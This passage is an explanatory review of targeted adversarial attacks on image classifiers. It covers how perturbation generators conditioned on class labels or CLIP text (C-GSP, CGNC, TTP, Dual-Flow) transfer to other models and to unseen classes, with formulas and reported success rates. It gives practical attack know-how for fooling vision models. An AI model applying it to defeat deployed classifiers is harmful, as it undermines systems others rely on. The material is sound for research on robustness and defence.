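# Targeted adversarial examples for unseen target classes

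## Targeted attacks and the kinds of transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. A common illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a photograph of a panda. A classifier labels the original "panda" and the altered copy something else, although the two pictures look the same to a person. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand. If the target is "teapot", the attack fails when the classifier labels the altered panda "bear".

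One way to mount such attacks is to train a second neural network, a generator, that takes a photograph as input and outputs the alteration. Generators are fast, but most work only for target classes in their training data. Since 2024, a few have gone further by taking a picture of the target class as input instead of its name. The size of this improvement is hard to judge from the published figures because papers use "transfer" to mean several different things, and an attack can do well on one and fail on another.

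### From pixels to a class

A digital image is an array of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. An image classifier is a function that turns this array into K scores, one for each class on its list. It computes the scores in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before using weights fixed by training.

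A network's features are the numbers in its inner layers. In the earlier layers they form a grid, perhaps 56 by 56 positions and later 14 by 14, and each feature corresponds to a place in the picture. Towards the end, most networks collapse the grid into a single list, which keeps much of the information about what is in the picture but loses most of the information about where it is. No single feature has a privileged meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated one unit of a layer, then did the same for random mixtures of units, and found that the images for the mixtures looked just as coherent as those for single units. They concluded that the layer as a whole represents the content.

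The last layer puts out the logits, the raw scores z₁ to z_K. A standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. The formula keeps the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the largest logit. An attacker can therefore get a panda image classified as a teapot by making the teapot logit the largest, without making the panda look like a teapot.

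### The targeted goal as a formula

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example", and their first formula was for a targeted attack. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a chosen label. They made AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, label several pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

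Most later work turns the problem round: it fixes the size of the change and counts how often the attack succeeds. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, state the goal in this way, here with slightly simpler symbols:

F(x′) = t, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The source image is x, the altered copy is x′, F(x′) is the class that the classifier reports, and t is the target class. The expression on the right is the largest change to any single pixel value, which may not exceed ε, the perturbation budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, follows common practice and sets ε to 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) use the same budget in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* and call it relatively large, though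 they judge the resulting changes hardly perceptible.

An untargeted attack succeeds when F(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct class. This condition is easier to meet than the targeted one because, with 1,000 classes, 999 predictions satisfy it, compared with one for a targeted attack.

### Surrogates, victims and generators

To find x′, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to raise the target class's score. The attacker computes it on a surrogate model, whose inner workings they can inspect. The model under attack is called the victim model. In a white-box test, the surrogate and the victim are the same model. In a black-box test, the attacker cannot inspect the victim. Some black-box attacks query the victim many times instead, but transfer-based attacks build the example on the surrogate without any queries and rely on it working on the victim too.

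A per-image attack computes the gradient for one source image, slightly changes the pixels, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Wang and colleagues allow 300 rounds for a targeted attack, and the whole process starts over for each new image.

A generator moves that work into a training phase. For each training image it outputs a perturbation, which the training program scales or trims to fit the budget and adds to the image. The surrogate scores the perturbed image, and a loss function measures how far the scores are from the attacker's aim. The training program uses the gradient of that loss to adjust the generator's weights while the surrogate stays frozen. After training, one pass through the generator gives a perturbation for any image. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) reports 0.28 milliseconds per image, against several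 minutes for a strong per-image attack at the time.

In a white-box test with a budget of 10, their generators also hit the target 89.1% of the time on average over ten randomly chosen classes. The method generalises across targets, as Poursaeed and colleagues inferred from this result, but only in the sense that one can repeat the training for another target. The loss contains a single fixed class, and the finished generator has no input for choosing a different one. A conditional generator has such an input, so the attacker can specify the target class. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) describes one, later known as C-GSP, in which a single network serves many target classes.

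### Four things that may carry over

New source images are the least demanding case. Practically every test uses images outside the training set, because a generator that worked only on its training photographs would be useless. In the extreme version, the attacker adds one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every picture. Poursaeed and colleagues got 52.0% with targeted universal perturbations, well below the 89.1% for perturbations that depend on the image. The new images may also differ in kind from the training images. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduces CGNC, a generator that takes the class name as its second input, and reports "cross-domain" tests in which the training images come from comics or from another photo collection. The target classes in those tests are still ones that the generator has trained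 on.

Another kind of transfer is cross-model transfer, in which an example built on one model also works on others. It was long the main obstacle for targeted attacks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) built per-image examples on each of five networks and tested them on the other four. Untargeted examples fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples reached their target every time on the network they were built on but only 0% to 4% of the time on the others, largely because they exploit details of one model. The rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 was 1%. Later attacks transfer much better. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, L2T, a per-image attack that computes its gradients on transformed copies of the image, had a targeted success rate of 80.5% between the same two architectures and 41.5% against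 a vision transformer, which has a very different design.

Cross-class transfer means success on target classes that were absent from training. The problem is specific to generators, because a per-image attack has no training phase and can target any class on the surrogate's list. A generator is trained on certain targets (its known classes), and whether it also works on unseen classes has to be tested.

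Finally, the victim may have a different set of classes. Liu and colleagues tested this early on by sending their pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial service. It returned a label close to the target for 18% of the targeted examples built on four networks at once and 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone. The researchers judged closeness themselves because the two sets of labels did not match. Gonçalves and colleagues made the test more reliable by using victims trained on seven other datasets, each with fixed labels. On one dataset, photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the victim gave the chosen label to about 6% to 13% of their generator's images, depending on the models, compared with 0.5% for random answers. They also call this "cross-domain", the term the other paper uses for a change of training pictures.

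A generator can transfer to new images and new models without transferring to new target classes. In a hypothetical example, an attacker trains a generator on one surrogate model with two targets, "cat" and "dog", and selects the target by giving the generator a picture of that class. When the target is "cat", the surrogate classifies 95% of new photographs of bicycles and lamps as "cat" after the generator alters them, and a second model does so for 70%. But when the attacker supplies a picture of a fish, the models classify the altered bicycles as "dog" or "bicycle", and hardly ever as "fish". The first two results don't rule out this failure, because a generator that had only learned one fixed pattern for "cat" and another for "dog" could achieve both results.

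Conversely, another generator might exploit quirks of its own surrogate to produce "fish" there but fail on the second model. And if a third model has the classes "trout", "carp" and "pike", success with "fish" on the first two doesn't show whether a picture of a trout would produce "trout" or "carp" on the third.

### The targeted success rate

The targeted success rate is the share of altered images that the victim model assigns to the chosen target class. Liu and colleagues called it the matching rate. When an experiment covers many targets, the published figure is usually an average over all of them. The untargeted rate counts every wrong answer, but the two rates often go by the same name. Wang and colleagues, for example, define "attack success rate" by a formula that counts any error. But their tables of targeted attacks must count hits on the target, since many entries for defended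 models are 0.0%, and those models have higher error rates than that even on clean photographs.

A targeted success rate can be compared with two baselines. The first is random guessing. A victim that picked uniformly at random among K classes would output the target 1/K of the time, which is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for 1,000. The second is the success rate on unmodified images. Experimenters normally exclude source images that belong to the target class, so an unmodified image counts as a success only if the victim misclassifies it as the target.

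Simple arithmetic connects the two. Suppose the victim misclassifies a share e of the images, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the target, which the experimenter picks evenly from the K − 1 other classes. The expected success rate is then

e / (K − 1)

If errors are spread evenly across 1,000 classes, a victim model that misclassifies a fifth of clean images will assign them to a given target class about 0.02% of the time (0.2/999). Sun and colleagues ran unaltered images through eight models and found the same average. An attack that causes every image to be misclassified without steering any toward the target would reach about 0.1% (1/999), so an increase from 0.02% to 0.1% may show only that the attack causes errors. Liu and colleagues measured 0% for random noise on all five networks, but they used only 100 images, and a sample that small would usually show zero even if the true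 rate were 0.1%.

With few classes, the baseline for random answers is high enough to mislead. Gonçalves and colleagues tested CGNC on victim models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, it scored 9.93% on CIFAR-10 and 0.96% on CIFAR-100. Both scores are about what random answers would give, so neither is evidence that the requested target had any influence, even though the first is about ten times the second.

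### ImageNet and the 200/800 split

Nearly all of these experiments use the subset of ImageNet from a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with one correct label per image. The validation set has exactly 50 images of each class, so it meets the condition of equal frequency. Some classes are very specific, including 120 dog breeds, and an attack that aims at one breed but gets another counts as a failure.

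To test cross-class transfer, Sun and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes into 200 known and 800 unseen ones. Gonçalves and colleagues used the same split so that their results would be comparable. The generator trains on the 325 images with the lowest classification loss from each known class, 65,000 in total. These images tend to be clear and unobstructed. Sun and colleagues chose 200 known classes because training on 10 or 50 gave little success on unseen classes, while 500 improved results too little to justify the longer training. The unseen classes are new only to the generator, since the surrogate model has normally learned all 1,000.

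Sun and colleagues choose 200 known classes that differ strongly from one another, because a generator reaches its known targets more often when they do. They represent each class by the average of its image features, start from one class at random, and keep adding the class that is on average least similar to those already in the group. The resulting group covers a wide range of ImageNet, so many of the 800 unseen classes are probably fairly similar to at least one known class.

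## Why targeted examples often fail on other models

Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that targeted examples almost never made a second model predict the target class, and many later attacks show the same drop in success. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this drop for several attacks in *Dual-Flow*. They built the examples on Inception-v3, an older convolutional network (one that computes each feature from a small patch of the previous layer), and tested them on six other classifiers, with eight target classes and a perturbation budget of 16. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

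| Attack | Type | On Inception-v3 | Average on six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | per-image | 99.90 | 0.48 |
| Logit | per-image | 99.60 | 3.18 |
| SU | per-image | 99.59 | 4.26 |
| C-GSP | generator | 93.40 | 51.08 |
| CGNC | generator | 96.03 | 52.80 |
| Dual-Flow | generator | 90.08 | 73.96 |

MIM (momentum iterative method) has the highest score on the surrogate and the lowest on the other models. In each round, it computes the gradient on the surrogate, adds it to a decaying sum of earlier gradients, and moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction of that sum. The sum keeps the direction steady from round to round, but the direction still comes from a single model. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that momentum by itself hardly improves targeted transfer, but randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation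 improves it a great deal. They think the random changes make the gradient less specific to the surrogate.

The choice of models matters at least as much as the attack. In each round, SU (short for "self-universality") attacks both the whole image and a randomly cropped piece of it, and pushes the surrogate's features for the two closer together, so that the perturbation depends less on the image content beneath it. When Sun and colleagues ran SU with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its targeted success rate was 83.15% on ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, but only 14.95% on Inception-v3 and 8.15% on a vision transformer. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern within one family. Its attack transferred better from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50 than to the much smaller ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is the weaker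 classifier. How much the victim differs from the surrogate seems to matter more than how strong the victim is.

Results also depend on the set-up. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, SU reaches only 6.2% on VGG-16 from ResNet-50, while Sun and colleagues got 75.6% on the closely related VGG-19. They combined SU with random resizing, momentum and a different loss, whereas the benchmark by default adds only momentum. The table above therefore shows how badly per-image attacks can transfer from a difficult surrogate, not that they always transfer badly.

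Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures, and nearly all of them fit the figures. The most useful experiments therefore change a proposed cause and measure transfer again.

### One region to reach

Targeted examples may fail on other models partly because a targeted attack has a narrower goal than an untargeted one. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain that the perturbation has to both hide the signs of the original class and produce signs of the target.

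A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Two good classifiers agree on most real photographs, but they can divide the space between those photographs quite differently. Suppose an attack aims to make a panda image register as a teapot, and the altered image lies in the surrogate's "teapot" region but in a second model's "bear" region. Both models misclassify the image, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attack fails on the second model. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes the same idea in terms of probability. Adversarial examples concentrate among images that are close to the source and that the surrogate assigns to the target class with high probability. A second classifier may give the target class a low probability for those images.

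Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels for an image. They sent it 100 images built on four networks together and checked whether the labels omitted the correct class and whether they included the target. With their best attack, the correct class was missing for 51% of the images, but the target was present for only 18%. A second attack also removed the correct class for 51% of the images but produced the target for only 7%. Success at removing the correct class therefore doesn't fully determine success at producing the target.

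They also varied the difficulty of the target by choosing it from different places in a classifier's ranking of all 1,000 classes for the unaltered image. An attack with the usual cross-entropy loss succeeded 89.9% of the time when the target was ranked second and 25.1% of the time when it was ranked last. This intervention supports the idea that some target regions are harder to reach than others.

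The narrowness of the goal explains why targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer, but not why, in the table at the start, it works for Dual-Flow and fails for MIM. All six attacks had the same eight targets and the same budget, and all reached the target on Inception-v3 at least 90% of the time, so a suitable perturbation was evidently available within the budget.

### The fading gradient

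Another explanation concerns the loss function. Most attacks use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. With the formula for p_t from the previous section, it becomes

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

To see how strongly this loss pushes the target's logit upwards, take the derivative with respect to z_t. The first term gives −1. The second gives exp(z_t) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_t again. The result is

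∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1

When the target's probability is 0.5, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit z_t is −0.5. At 0.99 it is −0.01, fifty times smaller in magnitude. Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, L = −z_t, whose derivative is −1 whatever the probability. The "Logit" attack in the table uses this loss.

When a model gives the target class a probability of 0.99, the exponential of the target's logit is 99 times the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. The target's logit is therefore only about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) above the log of that sum. If a second model scores the image differently enough to cancel this lead, the attack fails there. An attack that keeps raising the target's logit leaves more room for such differences.

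The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this account. When examples made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the two losses had nearly equal success rates after 20 rounds, 26.9% for cross-entropy and 29.3% for the logit loss. After 300 rounds, the rates were 42.6% and 72.5%. Earlier experiments had usually stopped after 20 rounds or fewer, so the difference had gone unnoticed. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 examples during the attack. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes rose quickly in the first few rounds and then changed little. Under the logit loss, it kept rising, although the logits of other classes rose too.

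There is a problem with this explanation, however, and it lies in the way these attacks use the gradient. The basic update is

x′ ← x′ − α · sign(g)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and α is the step size, for example 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. The sign function keeps only plus or minus for each pixel value. A gradient of 0.01 therefore moves a pixel exactly as far as a gradient of 1. MIM also divides each gradient by its total size before adding it to the sum. Applying the chain rule to cross-entropy makes the consequence clear:

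g = −(1 − p_t) · (∇z_t − Σ q_j ∇z_j), with q_j = p_j / (1 − p_t)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sum runs over all classes except the target. The gradient fades only because of the factor (1 − p_t), which scales every pixel's gradient equally. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, which this factor doesn't change, so apart from rounding errors, the fading can't slow the attack down.

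The remaining difference between the two losses is the direction of their gradients. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to a weighted average of its rivals, with most weight on the strongest ones, while the logit loss raises the target's logit without regard to the others. Changing the loss causes a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate gradient size as the reason.

Results with other losses also suggest that a constant gradient is not the whole remedy. Po+Trip, an earlier attack whose gradient grows during the attack, beat cross-entropy from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with a 54.7% success rate, but did worse than cross-entropy in some tests on several dissimilar models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its steps become too large, but the update rule above fixes the step length. C&W, a well-known loss that also works on logits directly, transferred consistently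 worse than the logit loss. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) improves on the logit loss by rescaling the logits and going back to cross-entropy.

The benefit also depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues got a targeted success rate of no more than 5.3% on any of the three other networks they tried, even with the logit loss and 300 rounds. This is consistent with the 3.18% that Chen and colleagues report.

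### Different parts of the image

*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui et al., 2025) argues that different models rely on different parts of the image when they score the target class. The paper examines this with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that contribute most to a class's score. In one example, the target was "marmoset", a small monkey, and the surrogate was VGG-16. The perturbation produced a marmoset signal in the lower part of a flower crown. On ResNet-50, the heat map for "marmoset" highlighted an area further to the right, and the attack failed on that model and two others.

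To measure the mismatch, they kept only the hottest parts of each map and calculated how much of the victim's highlighted area the surrogate's covered. For a cross-entropy attack built on VGG-16, average coverage over 200 images was 0.378 with ResNet-50 as the victim and 0.251 with Inception-v3.

They then changed the attack to spread evidence for the target across the whole image. In each round, their method divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random. It places each of the nine on its own otherwise blank image, then attacks these nine images and the full one together. Coverage rose to 0.645 for ResNet-50 and 0.504 for Inception-v3, and transfer improved with all six per-image attacks they tried. The Logit attack's average success rate over four victim models rose from 38.6% to 49.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and from 2.1% to 8.4% with Inception-v3.

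With this addition, per-image attacks can match generators. In a test with ten targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the improved Logit attack averaged 53.9%, against 47.3% for the generator C-GSP. CFM, which mixes features of other, unaltered images into the computation, reached 75.5% with the same addition. The wide gap between the two kinds of attack in Chen and colleagues' table therefore does not hold in general.

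It is less certain that attention explains the improvement, because the method changes several things at once. It computes gradients on ten versions of the image instead of one, which is a form of the random variation that Zhao and colleagues had already found helpful. It also makes the perturbation redundant, so losing one part matters less. A weakness of the coverage measure is that it rises whenever the surrogate's highlighted area grows, and would equal 1 if that area filled the picture.

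The success rates also don't follow coverage closely. Coverage doubled from VGG-16 to Inception-v3, but the cross-entropy attack's success rate only rose from 0.0% to 1.8%. On ResNet-50, the surrogate's area covered almost two thirds of the victim's, yet the attack still failed on more than four in five images. Apparently, an attack can put a signal in the right place and still fail because the victim doesn't respond to that kind of signal.

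### Class boundaries and class distributions

Naseer and colleagues offer a different explanation, which concerns the signal itself. They argue that most attacks depend on the boundaries one surrogate has learned between its classes, and that these boundaries vary more between models than the general appearance of a class does. Their generator, TTP, therefore learns from photographs of the target class as well as from the surrogate's scores. Each TTP generator serves a single target class.

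Suppose the surrogate gives a typical photograph of a fire truck a probability of 80% for "fire truck" and divides most of the rest between "ambulance" and "tow truck". Cross-entropy is lowest when the altered image gets 100% for "fire truck". TTP's main loss is lowest when the altered image has the same profile as the photograph, including the smaller probabilities. It compares the two profiles, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if they are identical:

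D(P‖Q) = Σ P_j log(P_j / Q_j)

TTP minimises the sum of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) because the two generally differ. It applies the same loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the source images, and adds a term that matches how similar the images in a batch are to one another.

In tests on ten targets, TTP had a 32.63% success rate when transferring from VGG-19 to a WideResNet, compared with 7.78% for GAP, the generators of Poursaeed and colleagues, and 2.01% for Po+Trip. Naseer and colleagues also tested what caused the improvement by adding the parts of their method one at a time. In a difficult transfer from ResNet-50 to a VGG-16 trained on stylised pictures, the matching loss alone more than doubled the success rate of GAP, which uses the same generator design with cross-entropy. Adding the altered copies brought another large gain, so part of TTP's advantage comes from variation in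 the training images rather than from matching.

Targeted transfer does not require a surrogate with class boundaries. With an ordinary classifier as the surrogate, the profiles that TTP compares are the probabilities for its 1,000 classes, so the matching loss could still depend on those classes. But Naseer and colleagues also trained their generator with MoCo as the surrogate, a network that had learned from unlabelled images and has no class boundaries. The resulting attack still transferred better than GAP did with a labelled surrogate.

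Training with cross-entropy doesn't prevent transfer. Dual-Flow uses it and has the highest average in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Among generators that serve one target each, they measured 31.14% for TTP and 36.16% for the older GAP when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. The order depends on the surrogate. When examples were made on ResNet-152 and tested on Inception-v3, TTP reached 62.03% and GAP 30.99%.

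An attacker also doesn't always need pictures of the target class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 75.9% on DenseNet-121 with the Logit attack, which uses no such pictures, and 79.6% with TTP, which does. When they halved the perturbation budget to 8, Logit did better, with 44.5% against 37.5% for TTP. They suspect that TTP depends on drawing visible patterns of the target, which need larger changes to the image.

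Results from M3D, a more recent generator, suggest that the underlying problem may be reliance on a single surrogate. M3D trains against two surrogate networks and combines a classification loss with a term that reduces the disagreement between them. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, it reached 89.2% on VGG-16 and 32.5% on a vision transformer, compared with 71.8% and 8.0% for TTP. The evidence supports the claim that perturbations fit one model too closely, but gives less support to the claim that matching the distribution of the target class is the way to avoid this.

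### Robust features in the surrogate

The remedies so far all change the attack, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) changed the surrogate instead in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They distinguish robust features, which a small perturbation can't easily change, from non-robust ones, which it can. A standard network uses both. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, makes the network rely more on robust features.

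The experiment used a ResNet-50 for every surrogate and varied only the size of the perturbation each was trained to withstand. The table lists this size as the robustness parameter. It is measured over the whole image, so it isn't comparable with the attack's budget, which is measured per pixel and was again 16. The victims were normally trained networks, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

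| Robustness parameter | Loss | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | cross-entropy | 9.6 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0 (standard) | logit | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | cross-entropy | 59.4 | 78.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | logit | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | cross-entropy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | logit | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

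A slightly robust surrogate raised the success of the Logit attack on the vision transformer from 3.9% to 33.4%, with no change to the attack. But raising the robustness parameter from 0.1 to 1 made the same attack less successful on the two convolutional networks. With the most robust surrogate in the table, cross-entropy did better than the logit loss on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. This may be because that surrogate is harder to fool, so the target's probability stays further from 1 and the cross-entropy gradient fades less.

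Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to how much the networks' features overlap. They argue that slightly robust networks use features that many other networks also use, whereas very robust networks ignore too many of the non-robust features that ordinary victims depend on. To test this, they altered images so that the surrogate's final-layer features resembled those of a chosen photograph. They then passed the altered image and the photograph through the victim and measured how similar its features were for the two. Over 9,900 pairs, the average similarity on VGG-16 was 0.333 with a standard surrogate, 0.528 at a parameter of 0.1, and 0.333 again at 5. On the vision transformer, it rose from 0.066 to 0.195, then fell to 0.086.

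Attack success thus increases with feature overlap. The surrogate's training is the best-tested of the proposed causes, since changing it alone changes transfer by a large factor. The role of robust features is less certain, because adversarial training also makes a network's scores change more smoothly as the pixels change, and this smoothness might itself help transfer. SASD-WS, an attack in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, retrains the surrogate so that its loss varies less sharply, without using adversarial examples in the way Springer and colleagues do. It reaches 82.2% on VGG-16 and 18.3% on the vision transformer, compared with 22.8% and 2.4% for the Logit attack on an ordinary surrogate. Either robust features or smoothness could explain these gains, and no experiment here separates the two.

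Robust training may also reduce the mismatch between the image areas that different models use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) traced classifiers' scores back to the pixels and found that standard networks tend to depend on small areas, while adversarially trained ones depend more on the meaningful parts of the object. Perturbations from the adversarially trained networks also transferred across a wider range of architectures. However, these tests measured lost accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about whether targeted examples transfer.

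Zeng and colleagues compared the two remedies more directly by running the Logit attack with and without their block method, using both standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates. Against Swin, a type of vision transformer, the blocks raised the success rate from 13.4% to 28.8% with the standard surrogate and from 23.2% to 41.6% with the robust one, so each remedy helped about as much with the other as without it. But against Inception-v3, the blocks added 13.2 percentage points with the standard surrogate (from 9.1% to 22.3%) and only 4.7 with the robust one (from 26.1% to 30.8%). The robust surrogate seems to have already removed part of the problem that the blocks address for that model.

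## Generators steered by a class label or name

C-GSP, CGNC and Dual-Flow, the three generators in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, each cover all eight targets with a single network, which needs a second input to specify the target. In C-GSP, this input is only the class's position in a list. Later generators use inputs that carry more information about the class.

### One generator for each class

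The simplest design takes no class label or name as input. Each TTP generator, a design by Naseer and colleagues, learns a single target class, so covering all of ImageNet requires training 1,000 of them. Sun and colleagues put the training time at 13.1 hours per class on one RTX 4090 graphics card, or 13,100 hours in total, which is about a year and a half. Their figures for C-GSP come to about 370 hours for all 1,000 classes.

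*Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first generator that can target any class in a dataset. It worked well on the surrogate network, but transfer to networks of a different design varied widely. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a ResNet as the attacked network, versions trained for one fixed target succeeded about 89% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% on ImageNet. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the attacked network, the better ImageNet version succeeded about 20% of the time.

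Later conditional generators differ in many details, but *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that they share one mathematical formulation. In its usual form, the training objective is

min over θ of E[ −log p_c(x + G_θ(x, c)) ], subject to ‖G_θ(x, c)‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a source image, c is a target class, and G_θ(x, c) is the perturbation from a generator with weights θ. p_c is the surrogate's probability that the altered image belongs to class c, so −log p_c is the cross-entropy loss. E is the average over randomly drawn pairs of images and targets.

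This objective requires neither correct labels for the source images nor pictures of the target class. The generator can learn about the target only from the surrogate's scores and any information in the input c.

### C-GSP: a position on a list

In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues represent the target class as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the target and a 0 for every other class. A small mapping network turns this into a shorter vector, the label vector.

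Meanwhile, the first layers of the generator turn the source image into a grid of features. C-GSP copies the label vector to every position of the grid and places it alongside the image features there. If the grid has N features per position and the label vector has M numbers, each position now holds N + M numbers. The remaining layers turn this combined grid into an array f, the same size as the image, and the perturbation is

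δ = ε · tanh(f)

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel can change by more than the budget. Some earlier generators cut off values beyond the limit, which makes the gradient exactly zero for those pixels. The slope of tanh shrinks for large values but never reaches zero, and at f = 2 it is still about 7% of its maximum.

C-GSP trains with the cross-entropy objective above, drawing 32 images and 32 targets at random for each step.

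With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the single C-GSP generator averaged 51.1% on six other models, compared with 45.1% for eight separate generators of an older type, CD-AP. One network can therefore handle eight targets without a large loss. The comparison isn't evidence that sharing a network helps, because Yang and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to the tanh step and to the way they blur perturbations during training.

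The generator also learns patterns that other networks classify as the target. Yang and colleagues took perturbations for 1,000 images, scaled them to the full range of pixel values, and fed them to classifiers without the original photographs. The average probability for the target class was 0.46 on DenseNet-201 and 0.35 on ResNet-152, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from the per-image attack MIM. The attack also works, though less often, when the generator is trained on a different kind of image. A generator trained on 50,000 comic images succeeded 60.4% of the time on DenseNet-201, compared with 79.9% for one trained on ImageNet.

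The one-hot vector contains no information about what a class looks like. Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so "tabby cat" is no closer to "Persian cat" than to "fire truck", and so the generator has to learn each class separately through the surrogate.

### CGNC: the class name

In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues replace the one-hot vector with text. Their method, CGNC, inserts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a …" and passes it to CLIP's text encoder, which returns 512 numbers. Because CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, names of things that look alike or appear in similar contexts tend to get similar numbers. The attacker still supplies only a name, and the information about how classes resemble each other comes from CLIP's training.

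A few small layers condense the 512 numbers to 16, and CGNC joins these to the image features in the same way as C-GSP, but at several stages instead of one. The full 512 numbers enter again in the second half of the generator, through two cross-attention layers:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V, with Q = zW_q, K = eW_k, V = eW_v

Here z is the image features, e is the text embedding, the three W matrices are learned, and d is the number of columns in Q and K. Such a layer normally compares each part of the image with each part of the text and uses the results to weight the text it mixes in. But in CGNC, the published dimensions give each target only one text vector. Because the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, that vector always gets a weight of 1, whatever the image contains. If the code follows the formula, the layer adds the same text information to every part of the image, and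 its benefit comes from supplying the text a second time rather than from matching it to parts of the image.

Fang and colleagues tested the text and the cross-attention layers separately and together. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, averaged over VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Target input | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention |
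|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 57.4 | 54.7 |
| CLIP text | 59.2 | 65.4 |

Text alone adds less than two percentage points, and cross-attention with a one-hot label makes the attack slightly worse. Only combining text with cross-attention produces a large gain. Without the condensing layers, the average falls to 53.2%, below the simplest version in the table.

More than half of CGNC's lead over C-GSP, though, comes from changes other than text and cross-attention, including training on altered copies of the source images and joining the label at several stages. On the three victim models for which both methods have figures in these tests, C-GSP averages 41.8%, CGNC without text or cross-attention 51.7%, and the full CGNC 59.7%.

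The size of the lead is also uncertain. When Fang and colleagues ran CGNC and C-GSP on all 50,000 validation images, CGNC was ahead by 9.8 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and by 19.7 with ResNet-152. But in that run C-GSP reached 45.3% when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, while Yang and colleagues reported 66.9% on a smaller set of images. If Yang and colleagues' original figures are used, CGNC's lead with Inception-v3 as the surrogate shrinks to less than two points.

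### 2D-TGAF: a rough picture of the class

A text embedding is a list of numbers with no spatial layout. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* that it therefore loses visual detail, and that the generator replaces the missing detail with whatever features the surrogate favours. Their generator, 2D-TGAF, uses a two-dimensional code instead.

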